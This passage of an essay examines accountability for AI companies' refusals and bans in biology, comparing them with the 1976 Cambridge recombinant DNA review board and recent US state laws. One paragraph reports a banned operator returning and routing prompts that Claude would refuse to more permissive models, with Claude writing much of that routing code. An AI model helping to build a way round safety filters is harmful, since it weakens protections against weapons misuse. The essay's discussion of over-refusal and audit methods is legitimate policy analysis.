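Anthropic would have had difficulty showing them the relevant evidence. Koblentz would want to see a scientist's publications, funding and institution before judging whether research belonged to a weapons programme, and all of these reveal who the scientist is. Grant applications contain unpublished ideas, and in a small field the best-qualified reviewer may be a competitor. Anthropic may also hold information from governments or other companies that it can't pass on. Some evidence was missing because the platform in the chikungunya case used a service that kept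 no record of conversations.

The scientists had no evident part in the process either. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how its team detects and investigates suspicious activity, tries to establish who is responsible and bans the accounts. The September report records no reply from any of the five. A company has good reason not to warn a suspected weapons maker in advance, but it could suspend the account first and then give the user a fixed time to respond to a reviewer who had not taken part in the investigation.

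Even a justified ban may achieve little. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days of being banned and later tested whether prompts that Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this routing, which the operator had told it was meant to reduce over-refusal.

The public has the opposite complaint about these cases. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching the attempts and publishing them, but wrote on LinkedIn that its efforts were voluntary. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar made the same point and called on Congress to ban the use of AI to create biological weapons. If a company stopped looking for such cases, nobody outside it would know what it had missed, so it would have nothing to explain.

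### The Cambridge citizens' board

In the summer of 1976, Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments that needed the second-highest level of containment. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed it, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause. After two crowded public hearings, the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold off on the riskier experiments. The city then appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it.

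The board had eight members, none of whom did recombinant DNA research. They included a physician, a structural engineer, a nurse, a nun, a professor of urban policy and a former mayor who ran a heating oil business. They spent several months questioning scientists on both sides.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under stricter conditions than NIH required. The universities would have to train laboratory staff, use weakened host bacteria for the higher-risk work, check those bacteria for antibiotic resistance, and put a community representative on their safety committees. A city committee would oversee them. In February the council made the main recommendations law and banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment.

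This arrangement met Bovens's definition much better than the Asilomar conference had. The scientists had to justify their plans to people who could question them, and the council could refuse permission. The board's members lacked training, but they neither banned whatever sounded frightening, which is the usual fear about lay control, nor simply deferred to the universities. Their report stated that knowledge could not justify risks unless "an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

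The case is one success in a city full of scientists, many of whom were willing to explain the dispute for free. The public was also easy to identify, since the people living near the laboratories would face the danger first. But a general-purpose AI model has users in many countries, and a pathogen made with its help could spread to countries where nobody uses it, so no city council represents everyone affected.

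Cambridge took about seven months from the first pause to the new law, while Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier in a few weeks. A citizens' board working at Cambridge's pace could not approve each revision, but it could set the tolerance for risk and attach conditions, much as the Cambridge board did. The Cambridge members could also read everything relevant to the hazards, because the NIH Guidelines were public. An AI company could not share its list of dangerous requests so freely.

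### Public input on the rules for models

AI companies have tried asking the public about their models' rules, mostly through surveys. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic turned the results into a constitution and trained a small experimental model on it. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own.

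The exercise had a small effect on the company's products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. The rest of the public's constitution remained an experiment.

Since 2025, OpenAI has collected views on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In August 2025 it published *Collective alignment*, for which more than 1,000 people from various countries compared possible answers to questions involving contested values. They mostly agreed with the existing text. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others.

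Both companies reported what they had done with the answers, but they chose the questions, interpreted the replies and kept the final decision. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation. The participants could not later ask why a suggestion had been dropped, so they gave the companies information but could not hold them to account.

The questions were also about general conduct. Everyone in the dispute over biology already agrees that a model should help with medicine and refuse to help with weapons, so a survey showing that most people want this adds little. It would be more useful to ask a citizen jury, of the kind Kitcher suggests, how many blocked research questions its members would accept to prevent one dangerous answer. Their reply could set the width of the safety margin.

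### Explaining refusals without helping attackers

Refused researchers and the public need to know the criteria before they can dispute a decision, but the criteria could also help attackers. If a notice told users exactly which detail had triggered a block, an attacker could remove that detail and try again. If appeals always gave full reasons, an attacker could learn to evade the classifier after enough attempts.

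Some kinds of explanation carry little of this risk. An attacker can already see when a request has been blocked, so telling an honest user that theirs was blocked gives little away. Naming a broad category such as "virus transmissibility" reveals slightly more. Companies have good reason to hide which specific step they consider dangerous. They could therefore publish the principles, categories and appeal procedure, and keep the detailed examples in a confidential annex.

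A company could use an annex to withhold rules that are embarrassing as well as rules that are dangerous to publish. **Cleared auditors**, who have passed a security check, could read the whole document, compare it with the public version and say whether each omission was necessary. They would need the power to publish their verdict without the company's approval. Governments usually grant security clearance only to their own citizens, which limits who could serve, and a body of American auditors might do little to reassure a virologist in Brazil.

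Published error rates would let people judge the boundary without seeing the criteria. Over-refusal is fairly easy to measure. If specialists examined 1,000 randomly chosen blocked requests and found 400 harmless, the harmless share of all blocked requests would probably lie between 37 and 43 per cent. A company could publish that figure for each field, along with the number of appeals and how many succeeded.

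Under-refusal is much harder to measure. If one answered request in 100,000 were dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none 99 times out of 100, and finding none would show only that the rate was probably below three in 1,000. Auditors would have to write dangerous test requests and count how many the model answered. The company could publish the percentage but not the requests, which the auditors would need to replace regularly so that nobody could train a classifier to pass the test.

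Specialists can disagree about which blocked requests are harmless, so an honest report of the error rate would include the share of requests on which the reviewers disagreed.

### What state laws require

Congress has not required AI developers to publish any of this, but three US states have passed laws that regulate the largest ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

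The California law already contains a version of the confidential annex. A developer may leave out details to protect public safety, national security or trade secrets. It must then describe the kind of information it removed, justify the omission as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

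These laws give the public a forum, since state officials can demand information and seek penalties. They offer much less to a refused researcher because they are meant to prevent catastrophes, and a classifier that blocks a harmless question about saponin doesn't cause a critical safety incident. An audit may not help either if the auditors only check whether a company has followed its own framework, since the framework itself may draw the boundary badly.

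These duties give scientists very little formal influence. California's Department of Technology must consider the views of academics, among others, when it recommends updates to the law's definitions. Academics can therefore comment on which developers and models the law covers, but scientific societies have no say in what those models refuse. A legislature that wanted to protect refused researchers could build on the existing requirements by adding over-refusal rates to the published framework and having the annual auditors re-examine a sample of rejected appeals.
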